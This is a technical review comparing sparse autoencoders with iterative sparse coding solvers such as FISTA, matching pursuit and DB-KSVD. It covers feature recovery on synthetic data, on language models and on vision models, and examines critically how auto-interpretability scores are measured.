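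Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly every combination of features and dimensions that O'Neill and colleagues tried. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. Its codes contained many tiny weights, and every latent was active until the researchers applied a threshold. At equal L0 after thresholding, it still had a higher MCC and a slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE. Least-angle regression, a classical algorithm for the L1 problem, generally gave a lower loss and a higher MCC than gradient-based sparse coding, for both the codes and the dictionary.

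The MLP's lead over the SAE grew slightly in a larger run with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. But the encoders in this run trained on the true codes, so the result doesn't show whether sparse coding would keep its advantage if it had to learn a dictionary of 1,000 atoms.

In these simulations, getting closer to the optimum improved the features. But the data suit the objective unusually well, because the features are independent, the number of active features is constant, and the dictionary has the right number of atoms. A method therefore gains nothing by merging features. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more common and stronger than others, the MCC when neither the codes nor the dictionary was known fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and sparse coding's advantage shrank.

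### New combinations of features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas a solver uses only the dictionary and the activation it is given. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore expected the amortisation gap to matter most when features seen in training appear in new combinations.

They illustrate the problem with three features in a plane. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain features 1 and 3. The strength of each feature present is uniform between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether z₁, the strength of feature 1, exceeds 0.5. Suppose the directions are again 120 degrees apart, but with length 2 for feature 1 and length 1 for the others. A linear classifier can be perfect on the training data if it measures the activation along a line perpendicular to feature 2's direction,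 where feature 2 has no effect. Feature 3 lowers this measurement, but that causes no errors in training because feature 1 is absent whenever feature 3 is present.

On the test data, the same classifier in effect checks whether z₁ > 0.5 + 0.5·z₃. It misses half of the cases where z₁ exceeds 0.5, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A solver avoids this error because the activation still determines the correct two-atom code.

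A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily solve this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units in a three-feature setting like this one. The larger encoder recovered the codes for the training pairs almost perfectly, but it assigned the test activations to pairs it had seen in training. The amortisation gap can therefore be large on new combinations of features even when it is close to zero on those seen in training.

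The main experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, ten of them active at a time. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the out-of-distribution test. A logistic classifier then predicted from each method's codes whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5, and a linear probe did the same from the raw activations.

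FISTA with the true dictionary was the upper bound, with an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. The paper's discussion of scale gives the method's MCC as at least 0.95, but the conclusion gives it as at least 0.83. The higher figure probably refers to familiar combinations, which the accompanying plot shows, and the lower one to new combinations. The paper calls both near-perfect, which is generous for 0.83. Still, at the largest sizes, even the lower figure is far above that of any method that had to learn its dictionary.

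DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, was more accurate than the linear probe on new combinations in problems with up to 500 features (0.92 compared with 0.83). The paper's conclusion gives this limit as 1,000 features. On larger problems, DL-FISTA was less accurate than the probe, and its MCC dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. The SAEs' codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

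A classifier can succeed on one label even if nearly all the other features are wrong, so downstream accuracy is a poor substitute for a recovery score. With 10,000 features, a linear map trained on the true feature strengths had an MCC below 0.1, yet its output for feature 1 still separated the two classes well.

Giving the SAEs more dimensions didn't help much either. In problems with 50 to 200 features, FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to near-perfect recovery once there were about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of features and k is the number active. For 100 features with ten active, that is about 46 dimensions. The SAEs improved as dimensions were added but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5, even where theory guarantees that a solver can succeed.

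### Replacing the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the effects of the encoder and the dictionary by computing codes for trained SAEs in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA on the same dictionary starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's code. All three gave an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on problems small enough for it to succeed. The researchers conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck and that better inference can't make up for atoms that point in the wrong directions.

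They then checked the atoms directly and measured the precision of the active latents.

| Measure | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of DL-FISTA's atoms to the true ones | Above 0.9 | About 0.25 |
| Similarity of the TopK SAE's atoms to the true ones | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Precision, TopK | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Precision, ReLU | About 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Precision, JumpReLU | About 0.1 | 0.005 |

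With 100 features and ten active, a latent chosen at random would be right 10% of the time. The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of their latents, so they were hardly selective. With 5,000 features, even TopK activated the right number of latents but nearly always the wrong ones. Refitting the weights by least squares for the latents an SAE had chosen made recovery worse, so the main problem was the choice of latents. The figures for TopK's atoms are less certain than the rest, because their similarity is given as above 0.9 at every size in one of the paper's captions, which contradicts the text.

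The paper's summary of the swap is also too strong. FISTA used a sparsity penalty of 0.1, while the SAEs were trained with 0.0001. When the researchers varied the penalty for 5,000 features, FISTA's best setting raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries. The gain is sizeable, though the score is still far below the upper bound, and an appendix describes the improvement from FISTA as consistent.

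The largest exception is the TopK SAE with 100 features, which learned a good dictionary. DL-FISTA had an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations when it started from this dictionary, and reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates. From a random dictionary, it started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. In a separate experiment of the same size, the TopK SAE's own codes had an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the encoder roughly doubled the MCC.

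This fits the results of O'Neill and colleagues, whose solver also helped most when the dictionary was right. A better solver adds much less when the dictionary is bad. If swapping one into a language model's SAE brought no improvement, that would therefore be weak evidence that inference doesn't matter, since the dictionary may be too poor for the solver to help.

### Too little data for large dictionaries

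DL-FISTA may fail on large problems simply because the training data contain too few examples of each feature. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning large dictionaries, but they trained on 5,000 activations whether there were 50 features or 10,000. With ten features active at a time, each of 100 features occurs about 500 times in the training data, while each of 10,000 features occurs about five times.

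In the paper's tests with 100 features, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000, when each feature occurred about 100 times. Giving 10,000 features the same number of occurrences would take 100,000 activations, 20 times as many as the experiment with 10,000 features used.

With 5,000 features or more, memorising the 5,000 training activations also scores better on the training objective than the true dictionary does. A dictionary of that size can store each activation as its own atom and reconstruct it perfectly with one active latent. Its L1 penalty is no higher than the true dictionary's, because the length of a sum of vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths. A perfect optimiser would therefore memorise the data and learn nothing about the features.

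DL-FISTA's failure at scale therefore shows little about how it would do with ample data. A lack of data is a weaker explanation for the SAEs' failure, at least on small problems. With 100 features, increasing the training data from 100 to 100,000 activations barely helped the TopK and ReLU SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Matching pursuit and hierarchies

The experiments so far compare an SAE's encoder with a solver that takes many steps. The MP-SAE, which computes its codes by matching pursuit, is a compromise between the two. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *From Flat to Hierarchical* to handle concepts that form a hierarchy.

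As in the earlier example with three atoms, matching pursuit subtracts each selected atom's contribution before selecting the next. The remainder is perpendicular to the atom just selected, so the next atom has to account for something that atom left over. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits a hierarchy in which "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions, while the directions for different breeds may overlap. Matching pursuit can select the general concept first and then use the specific one to account for what remains.

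One test used 20 synthetic concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged child concepts with their parents, which is called feature absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that wrongly opposed each other. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations when the siblings' directions overlapped moderately or less, but it also failed when they overlapped heavily.

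On four vision models, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same L0. Its atoms overlapped more with one another across the whole dictionary, but the ones it selected for a given input overlapped less. On image and caption data from CLIP, which represents both in one space, more of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both images and text. Reconstruction never gets worse when matching pursuit takes more steps, so users can change the L0 after training, whereas a TopK SAE's reconstruction can get worse if its L0 differs from the one used in training.

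Costa and colleagues take the better reconstruction as indirect evidence that the MP-SAE finds features that no single linear readout can detect. They don't call it a superior architecture, and they note that a greedy method can be brittle and may not suit data without a hierarchy. Their direct evidence about true features comes from 20 concepts, and the vision results can't show whether the additional variance the MP-SAE explains comes from real features.

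### Better reconstruction with worse features

*SynthSAEBench* tests that interpretation, because every feature in its data is linear by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with 34 active on average. Some features are up to several hundred times more common than others. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a child can be active only when its parent is and siblings are never active together. The features also have weaker random correlations. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. They trained each SAE on 200 million samples.

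Of the five architectures, the MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Its additional loss terms move it away from the optimum for reconstruction alone, and this improved its features. Even so, its best F1 was about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

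Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 without changing the number of features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and every SAE except the MP-SAE explained less of the variance. The MP-SAE explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. It most likely used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction. The better fit to the vision models could have the same cause, so it isn't good evidence for features that linear readouts miss.

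A rough calculation shows how accidental overlaps can help. If a vector is unrelated to any atom, such as the sum of some features that the dictionary lacks, the best match among 4,096 random atoms still captures about 0.9% of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Matching pursuit subtracts that part and searches again, so the chance matches add up over 25 steps, and do so faster in fewer dimensions. A one-step encoder gains less from them because atoms that point partly along the same vector also overlap with one another, and the encoder counts the shared part more than once.

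These chance matches also affect the dictionary, because training adjusts each atom to fit the activations in which matching pursuit selects it. If many of those selections are chance matches, the atom moves away from any true feature. This would explain the low MCC, which *SynthSAEBench* computes from the atoms alone.

The result is the clearest case in which a more capable encoder improved the fit and worsened the features. It doesn't show that every solver would do this, because the comparison leaves out FISTA and OMP. Each SAE also learned its own dictionary, so the comparison can't separate matching pursuit's effect on the codes from its effect on training. The small dictionary probably matters too, because with only a quarter as many atoms as features, there is always a remainder that no correct atom can explain. O'Neill and colleagues had an atom for every feature, which may be why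 better solvers helped in their tests.

The mismatch in size may also explain some of the conflict with Costa and colleagues' hierarchy test. The depth of the hierarchy probably doesn't explain it, because when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a tree with up to six levels below the root, the MP-SAE still had the best reconstruction and poor features.

### When too few latents are active

*Sparse but Wrong* used a toy model to show that too strict a sparsity limit can also make the best-fitting atoms differ from the true features, even when those features have no accidental overlap.

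Take two perpendicular features, both of strength 1, and two atoms of which only one may be active at a time. Each feature occurs alone with probability s, and both occur together with probability c. Let each atom tilt by an angle α from its own feature towards the other. When a feature occurs alone, the tilt causes a squared error of sin²α. When both occur, the error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2α. The expected error is therefore

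2s·sin²α + c(1 − sin 2α)

and it is lowest when tan 2α = c/s. The best tilt is zero only if the features never occur together. If each feature occurs alone 10% of the time and both occur together 5% of the time, the best tilt is about 13 degrees. It lowers the expected error from 0.05 to 0.038, which is 24% below that of the true atoms. As the features come to occur together more and more often, α approaches 45 degrees and the two atoms merge.

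If the code may use two atoms, the true dictionary has no reconstruction error, so tilting its atoms cannot reduce the error. The problem therefore comes from the limit on active atoms rather than from the solver. However, when *SynthSAEBench* loosened this limit by raising the L0, latents responded more often when their features were absent, although they missed fewer occurrences of those features.

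*SynthSAEBench* also tests the effect of correlation on a larger scale. Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most SAEs, slightly lowered their F1 scores, and had mixed effects on MCC. The direction agrees with the calculation, but the effect was much smaller than that of superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it was overshadowed by superposition and the hierarchy, itself an extreme form of correlation.

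### How realistic the generators are

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because their generators differ so much.

| | O'Neill and colleagues | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 50 to 10,000 | 16,384 |
| Active at once | 3 | 10 | 34 on average |
| Atoms per feature | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Training activations | About 1,000 | 5,000 in the test of scale | 200 million |
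| Relations between features | None | Some combinations missing from training | Hierarchy, exclusion and correlation |

*SynthSAEBench* comes closest to the conditions of training SAEs on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of its activations to that of activations in a layer of Pythia-160M. A feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to the overlap in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B if it represented a billion features. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns from language models: Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct activations poorly, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. This agreement is encouraging, although the same rankings could have different causes in language models.

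The two authors describe the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is fair for SAEs in general but less convincing for the ranking of architectures, because a real model may have regularities that are absent from random directions and that one architecture can use. For example, siblings in the benchmark's hierarchy have unrelated directions, whereas Costa and colleagues cite evidence that concepts on the same level of a hierarchy often overlap in language models. An MP-SAE might do better on such data, or the additional overlap might cause more errors.

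All of these generators build activations from features that each have a single direction, so the tests don't cover concepts that seem to need several dimensions in language models, such as the days of the week. Whether a better solver helps or harms depends on how many features there are, how many are active at once and how strongly they are correlated, and nobody knows these values for a language model.

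The missing combinations in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments are also unusually systematic, since half of the other features never occur with feature 1 in training. A large text corpus probably has milder gaps, which would give an encoder more chance to learn the right codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so researchers would have to build one to run the same test on a language model.

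## Automated interpretability scores when sparse codes improve

Researchers can't compute recovery scores on real activations, so they usually use auto-interpretability scores instead. An ideal test of optimality's effect on these scores would keep a trained SAE's dictionary fixed, compute one set of codes with the encoder and another with a solver at the same L0, and score the same latents under both. Researchers have come close several times, but each time they either changed something else as well or didn't compute the scores.

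### The size of the gap on real activations

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) credits Google DeepMind's interpretability team with the first attempt to replace the encoders of trained SAEs with a solver. In 2024 the team used gradient pursuit, which selects atoms greedily, as OMP does. After each selection, it improves the weights with a single gradient step instead of refitting them exactly, which suits the chips that run neural networks. At the same L0, these codes preserved clearly more of the language model's performance than the encoders' codes. Gradient pursuit also beat a version that kept the encoder's choice of latents and only refitted their weights, so part of the gain came from choosing different latents.

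The team did not compute auto-interpretability scores, but they looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference between the two kinds of code. For one latent they plotted, the encoder and the solver largely agreed on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones.

Mendoza-Smith measured the gap on a different kind of SAE, the Expander SAE. Each of its atoms has non-zero values in only d of the activation's coordinates, at random positions that stay fixed during training, so the dictionary stores only d numbers per atom. On activations from Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, OMP lowered the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% compared with the trained encoder, for every d and L0 tested. Two other classical solvers also beat the encoder, but by less.

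Ordinary SAEs may well have a smaller gap. An Expander SAE uses the same matrix to encode and decode, so its encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each atom and adds an offset. This is close to the crude rule in the earlier three-atom example, which counts overlaps twice. An ordinary SAE has separate encoder weights and can learn to reduce some of this interference.

On two larger models, Mendoza-Smith also measured loss recovered, where 1 is perfect. All the codes in the table have an L0 of 64.

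| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, OMP | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, d = 7 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, d = 30 | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Expander, d = 102 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Ordinary, 240 atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Ordinary, 816 atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The ordinary SAEs gained at most 0.007 from OMP. But Mendoza-Smith had shrunk them to match the storage of the Expander SAEs, which left them with fewer atoms than the activations' 2,048 dimensions. With so few atoms, there is little overlap for a solver to resolve, so the small gain is weak evidence about how much an SAE of normal width would gain.

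A full-size ordinary SAE with 16,384 atoms and its own encoder recovered 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama. For the smallest Expander dictionary, OMP removed about half of the shortfall on Qwen and a third on Llama. Most of the remaining shortfall presumably comes from the dictionary, which also limited the solvers on synthetic data.

Mendoza-Smith collected interpretability ratings that, by the paper's convention, describe the trained encoders, not the OMP codes. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated 25 latents from each SAE for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told which SAE a latent came from. On Pythia-70M, the ordinary SAE scored 3.59, with a reconstruction error of 0.342. The Expander SAE scored 3.72 with d = 200 (error 0.415) and 2.83 with d = 7 (error 0.541).

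Coherence therefore didn't visibly change when the error was 21% higher than the ordinary SAE's, but it was clearly lower when the error was 58% higher. The sample is too small for finer conclusions. If the paper's margins of about 0.19 are standard errors, two SAEs would have to differ by roughly half a point for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. A test of this size might not detect an improvement as modest as OMP's.

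### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues made the most direct comparison of interpretability. They trained three models on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each model learned a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. The first was an SAE with the usual ReLU encoder, and the second (the MLP) added a hidden layer of 8,448 units to the encoder. The third had no encoder and computed its codes by iterative sparse coding, with 100 gradient steps per batch.

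They then drew 500 latents at random from each model. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent after reading the ten tokens that activated it most strongly, in context, and the output words that its atom most promotes or suppresses. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to judge new examples with marked tokens, a method called fuzzing.

| | SAE | MLP encoder | Iterative sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
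| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | About 18.6 |
| Latents that never respond | 11% | 22% | None |
| Median F1 | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The sparse coding model never set a weight to exactly zero, so its L0 counts only weights above 0.00001.

The MLP results give some support to the idea that better codes are easier to interpret. The MLP reconstructed the activations more accurately than the SAE while using fewer latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't require a simple encoder. The result is evidence against the fear that a more powerful encoder would produce latents nobody can describe, but it doesn't address the other worry they mention, that such an encoder might find features the network doesn't use.

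The experiment also can't show that the better codes caused the higher score. Each model learned its own dictionary, so the MLP's atoms may have been better than the SAE's, or just different. On synthetic data, the MLP's dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's, even though its codes were no better. The MLP also left twice as many latents unused as the SAE, and the ones it did use may not be comparable with the SAE's.

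It is even harder to tell whether iterative sparse coding came closer to the optimum than the SAE, because its error was higher but it used about half as many latents. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised sparse coding for an experiment of this scale, and attribute its low score to poor training. On synthetic data, the same general approach had recovered features better than both the SAE and the MLP. Its result on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence either way about solvers.

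### How much the GPT-2 scores can bear

The median F1 of about 0.6 for the SAE and sparse coding models is low. If half of the examples are correct, a judge that called every example correct would get an F1 of 0.67, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Explanations for at least half of the latents in these models did no better than that. Either those latents were hard to describe or the procedure handled them badly. The MLP's 0.83 is clearly above this baseline, but part of its lead may reflect how the test treats different kinds of latent.

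Fuzzing favours latents tied to particular words, so the MLP could score higher without having found better features if it learned more of these latents. Its three published examples suggest this possibility, since they respond to the word "to" before a verb of purpose, the word "than" in comparisons, and concrete nouns in lists. But three examples can't establish that the MLP learned more such latents, and the SAE's examples are just as narrow, including one that responds to "first" in the phrase "first come, first served".

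There is also a mistake in the statistics. O'Neill and colleagues compared the three sets of scores with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether some groups rank higher on average. Its statistic H can be written as

H = (N − 1) × (variation in ranks between groups) / (total variation in ranks)

where N is the number of scores. The fraction can't exceed 1, so H can't exceed N − 1. Three samples of 500 give a limit of 1,499, and without tied scores the limit is about 1,332, even if every score in one group is higher than every score in the next. The preprint reports 1,856.33. Its appendix on the scoring procedure gives no larger sample that would explain the number. The test may have treated individual predictions as separate observations, or the figure may simply be wrong.

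This doesn't invalidate the main result, because medians of 0.6 and 0.83 from 500 latents each are unlikely to differ by chance. But even a correct test would show only that this MLP's latents score higher than this SAE's. Whether another MLP would beat another SAE depends on how much scores vary between training runs, and 500 latents from one run don't measure that variation.

In the preprint's abstract, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that advanced encoders achieve "similar interpretability", although they already reported the MLP's higher score in the main text. They changed the phrase to "greater interpretability" in the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The new wording fits the MLP but not iterative sparse coding, the only one of the three methods that solves a new problem for each activation.

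### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

Valentin and colleagues tested DB-KSVD, which replaces both the encoder and the training procedure. It is a version of K-SVD that computes the codes with matching pursuit and includes several changes that made it fast enough to use on Gemma-2-2B.

The first change speeds up matching pursuit, which needs the inner product of every atom with the residual r at each step. Computing these from scratch is slow. But when the method selects atom dⱼ and subtracts its contribution, the inner products change in a predictable way:

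Dᵀr_new = Dᵀr − ⟨r, dⱼ⟩ Dᵀdⱼ

The last factor, Dᵀdⱼ, contains the overlap of atom j with every atom in the dictionary. These overlaps are the same for all activations, so the program computes them once and stores them. Each step then only finds the largest number in a list, looks up a column and subtracts a multiple of it. Coding one activation usually takes less than a millisecond.

The second change is to how K-SVD updates atoms. K-SVD fits each atom to what the others leave unexplained, which involves a very wide matrix when there are many activations. Valentin and colleagues multiply this matrix by its own transpose and find the best direction from the result, which is 2,304 by 2,304 regardless of the number of activations.

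Classical K-SVD also updates the atoms one after another, so that each update can use the latest version of all the others. DB-KSVD updates as many atoms at once as the computer has workers, 128 in these experiments, and then shares the results. This is not exactly the same algorithm, but it converged almost as quickly in the experiments. Finally, each round uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole data set, so forty rounds used 2.6 million. For 4,096 atoms and an L0 of 20, training took about eight minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original algorithm.

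They trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 20, 40 or 80, and evaluated them on six of the *SAEBench* metrics. They also tried a Matryoshka version, which fits a small group of atoms first and then fits each larger group to what the earlier groups left unexplained. The table gives the results for 4,096 atoms.

| Metric | DB-KSVD compared with the ReLU SAE | DB-KSVD compared with newer SAEs | Effect of the Matryoshka version |
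|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Competitive | Slightly worse |
| Auto-interpretability | Not better | Worse | Better |
| Absorption | Better | Competitive | Better |
| Sparse probing | Better, with one exception | Competitive | No clear change reported |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Better | Competitive | Slightly worse |
| RAVEL | Better | Competitive | No clear change reported |

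The newer SAEs include the Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, one of the strongest in the suite. Most of the pattern held with 16,384 atoms, where DB-KSVD also did much better on absorption than almost all of the SAEs. The results on Pythia-160M were similar, although Valentin and colleagues had no RAVEL scores for SAEs to compare with.

DB-KSVD's latents scored no higher on auto-interpretability than the ReLU SAE's, even though DB-KSVD did better in nearly every other respect, including loss recovered. The two methods differ in both their dictionaries and their codes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of better inference.

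### Why DB-KSVD's latents were harder to describe

Valentin and colleagues suspect that overlapping atoms are the cause. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, especially at low L0, many atoms pointed in almost the same direction as another atom. The Matryoshka version had fewer of these near-duplicates and scored higher on auto-interpretability.

Near-duplicate atoms would lower the score by splitting a concept between latents. Suppose two atoms both point roughly in the direction for "dog". Matching pursuit selects whichever is slightly closer to the activation and subtracts its contribution, which leaves little for the other to explain. Each latent is then active on only some mentions of dogs. A judge who reads the explanation "mentions of dogs" will predict activity on all of them and be wrong about many. A slower solver wouldn't help, because the two atoms fit almost equally well.

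The results with 16,384 atoms only partly fit this account. These dictionaries had few near-duplicates even without the Matryoshka structure, and, as the account predicts, adding the structure no longer raised the auto-interpretability score by much. But if near-duplicates were the only problem, plain DB-KSVD should also have matched the SAEs at this size, and Valentin and colleagues don't claim that it did.

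Negative weights may also contribute to DB-KSVD's low score on language models. A standard SAE's weights are zero or positive, whereas about half of DB-KSVD's non-zero weights were negative in the vision experiments. A latent that can take either sign may respond to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative, and one short description would have to cover both. For images, Valentin and colleagues reversed the sign of latents that were negative on average before scoring them. They describe no such step for the language models, so some of the low score could come from how the benchmark handles negative weights.

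### The same solver with two dictionaries

The vision experiments allow a cleaner comparison. Valentin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and DB-KSVD on activations from two sizes of the image model DINOv2. They then discarded the SAE's encoder and computed codes for both dictionaries by matching pursuit, so any difference in the results comes from the dictionaries. Both had 4,096 atoms, and the activations came from about 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labelled classes.

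For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short phrase describing what the eight images that most activated a latent had in common. CLIP then rated how well the phrase matched each of 100 other images, half with the next-highest activations and half random. The score is the rank correlation between CLIP's ratings and the latent's activations. Sparse probing used a single latent to detect each ImageNet class. Each cell gives the SAE's result first and DB-KSVD's second.

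| Model | L0 | Variance explained | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (384 dimensions) | 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.781 / 0.796 | 0.907 / 0.833 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.723 / 0.817 | 0.915 / 0.851 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.694 / 0.803 | 0.924 / 0.861 |
| DINOv2-B (768 dimensions) | 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.794 / 0.804 | 0.924 / 0.846 |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.797 / 0.802 | 0.932 / 0.893 |
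| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.778 / 0.803 | 0.942 / 0.926 |

DB-KSVD's dictionary fitted the activations better in every case and scored higher on auto-interpretability. Its lead in interpretability reached 0.11 on the smaller model. On the larger model it was at most 0.025, which may be just noise, since each score averages only 100 latents.

Sparse probing reversed the ranking. A single latent from the SAE's dictionary detected an ImageNet class better than one from DB-KSVD's in all six cases, by 0.016 to 0.078. With five latents, the SAE's lead shrank to between 0.003 and 0.013, so DB-KSVD's codes contained nearly the same information about the classes but spread it over several latents.

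The comparison isn't quite even, because DB-KSVD learned its atoms with matching pursuit, while the SAE's atoms were trained with a different encoder. This probably helped DB-KSVD fit the activations better. It also makes the SAE's lead in probing more impressive, since the lead remained when its codes came from matching pursuit.

Which dictionary is better thus depends on the measure of interpretability. A dictionary can do well on auto-interpretability and poorly on sparse probing if its latents are easy to describe but don't correspond to the concepts people look for. Someone who wants a latent for a particular concept would have been better off with the dictionary that had the worse fit.

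### Whether SAEs are already close to the limit

Valentin and colleagues raise the possibility that DB-KSVD and SAEs are both close to the best that can be achieved for a problem of this size, because the two methods score similarly on *SAEBench* despite optimising in completely different ways. If so, further work on solvers would bring little improvement.

Agreement between unlike methods is some evidence that their solutions are good, because two unrelated optimisers are unlikely to get stuck in the same bad one. However, these methods share the goal of finding a dictionary that reconstructs each activation from a few atoms, so they could agree because they are approaching the same wrong answer. DB-KSVD also computes its codes by plain matching pursuit, so even its codes fall short of what a slower solver could find.

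The scores are a better reason for doubt. With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD did much better on absorption than nearly all the SAEs, so those SAEs can't have been at the limit on that metric. DB-KSVD can't have been at the limit on auto-interpretability either, since the newer SAEs did better. The Matryoshka structure raised or lowered several scores without changing the number of atoms or the L0. On DINOv2-S with an L0 of 64, DB-KSVD left 5.8% of the variance unexplained and the SAE's dictionary left 13.4%. Some of that difference may come from negative weights and the change of encoder, but it is too large to ignore.

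Similar scores can also result from a measure too insensitive to detect differences, as Chanin's checks of SCR and sparse probing against known features suggest. Two methods can agree closely while both fall well short, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did in *SynthSAEBench*.

The amount of data is another limit. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of samples needed to learn a dictionary grows with the square of its size. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms would then require 16 times as many samples, but they used 2.6 million for both because reconstruction had stopped improving after about 1.3 million. Rare features contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so it can level off before they are learned. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only two or three times in the data set, too few for any algorithm to learn its direction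 reliably. The researchers acknowledge that more data might be necessary.

A narrower, more defensible reading of the result is that, for this model and objective, a well-trained modern SAE is close enough to a classical method that switching brings no obvious gains across the benchmark. The result does not establish how far either method is from the features the model uses.

### What an average score can miss

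A better solver may mostly change a latent's weak activations, while automated explanations are usually based on its strongest ones. In Google DeepMind's comparison, the encoder and the solver agreed when a latent was strongly active and disagreed when it was weakly active. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the top ten tokens for each latent, and they note that this could hide how a latent behaves at lower strengths. If a solver removed hundreds of false weak activations but left the top ten alone, the explanation would stay the same, and the score would improve only if the test examples included enough weak activations. Sampling examples across the whole range of strengths would make the test more sensitive to the errors solvers are supposed to correct.

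The score also rates each latent separately, although a sparse code is meant to explain a whole activation. Valentin and colleagues show the five most active latents for several images, with GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. For a photograph of a honeycomb, two of them are "Honeycomb structures" and "Hexagonal patterns in textured surfaces", but the list also includes red stage curtains and web pages full of text. The code for a cocker spaniel includes latents for chocolate Labradors, black puppies and Scottish terriers. Each description may fit the images that activate its latent most, yet together they describe the picture strangely. An atom can enter a code because it happens to fit what the other atoms left over, as happened with the chance matches on synthetic data, and a judge who sees only the latent's top examples will not notice this.

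How often a latent is active also affects the score. The latent for "first come, first served" had an F1 of 1.0, which isn't surprising, since other text almost never contains the phrase. Such a latent counts as much towards the average as one that is active in every paragraph. A method could therefore raise its score by learning many rare, narrow latents without making a typical activation any easier to understand. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average living latent was active on about 0.24% of tokens in both the SAE and the MLP, so a difference in average frequency doesn't explain the MLP's lead. With iterative sparse coding, the average living latent was active on about 0.11% of tokens. The methods could still differ in their mix of common and rare latents. Weighting each latent by its contribution to the reconstruction would show whether the describable latents also account for most of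 the reconstruction.

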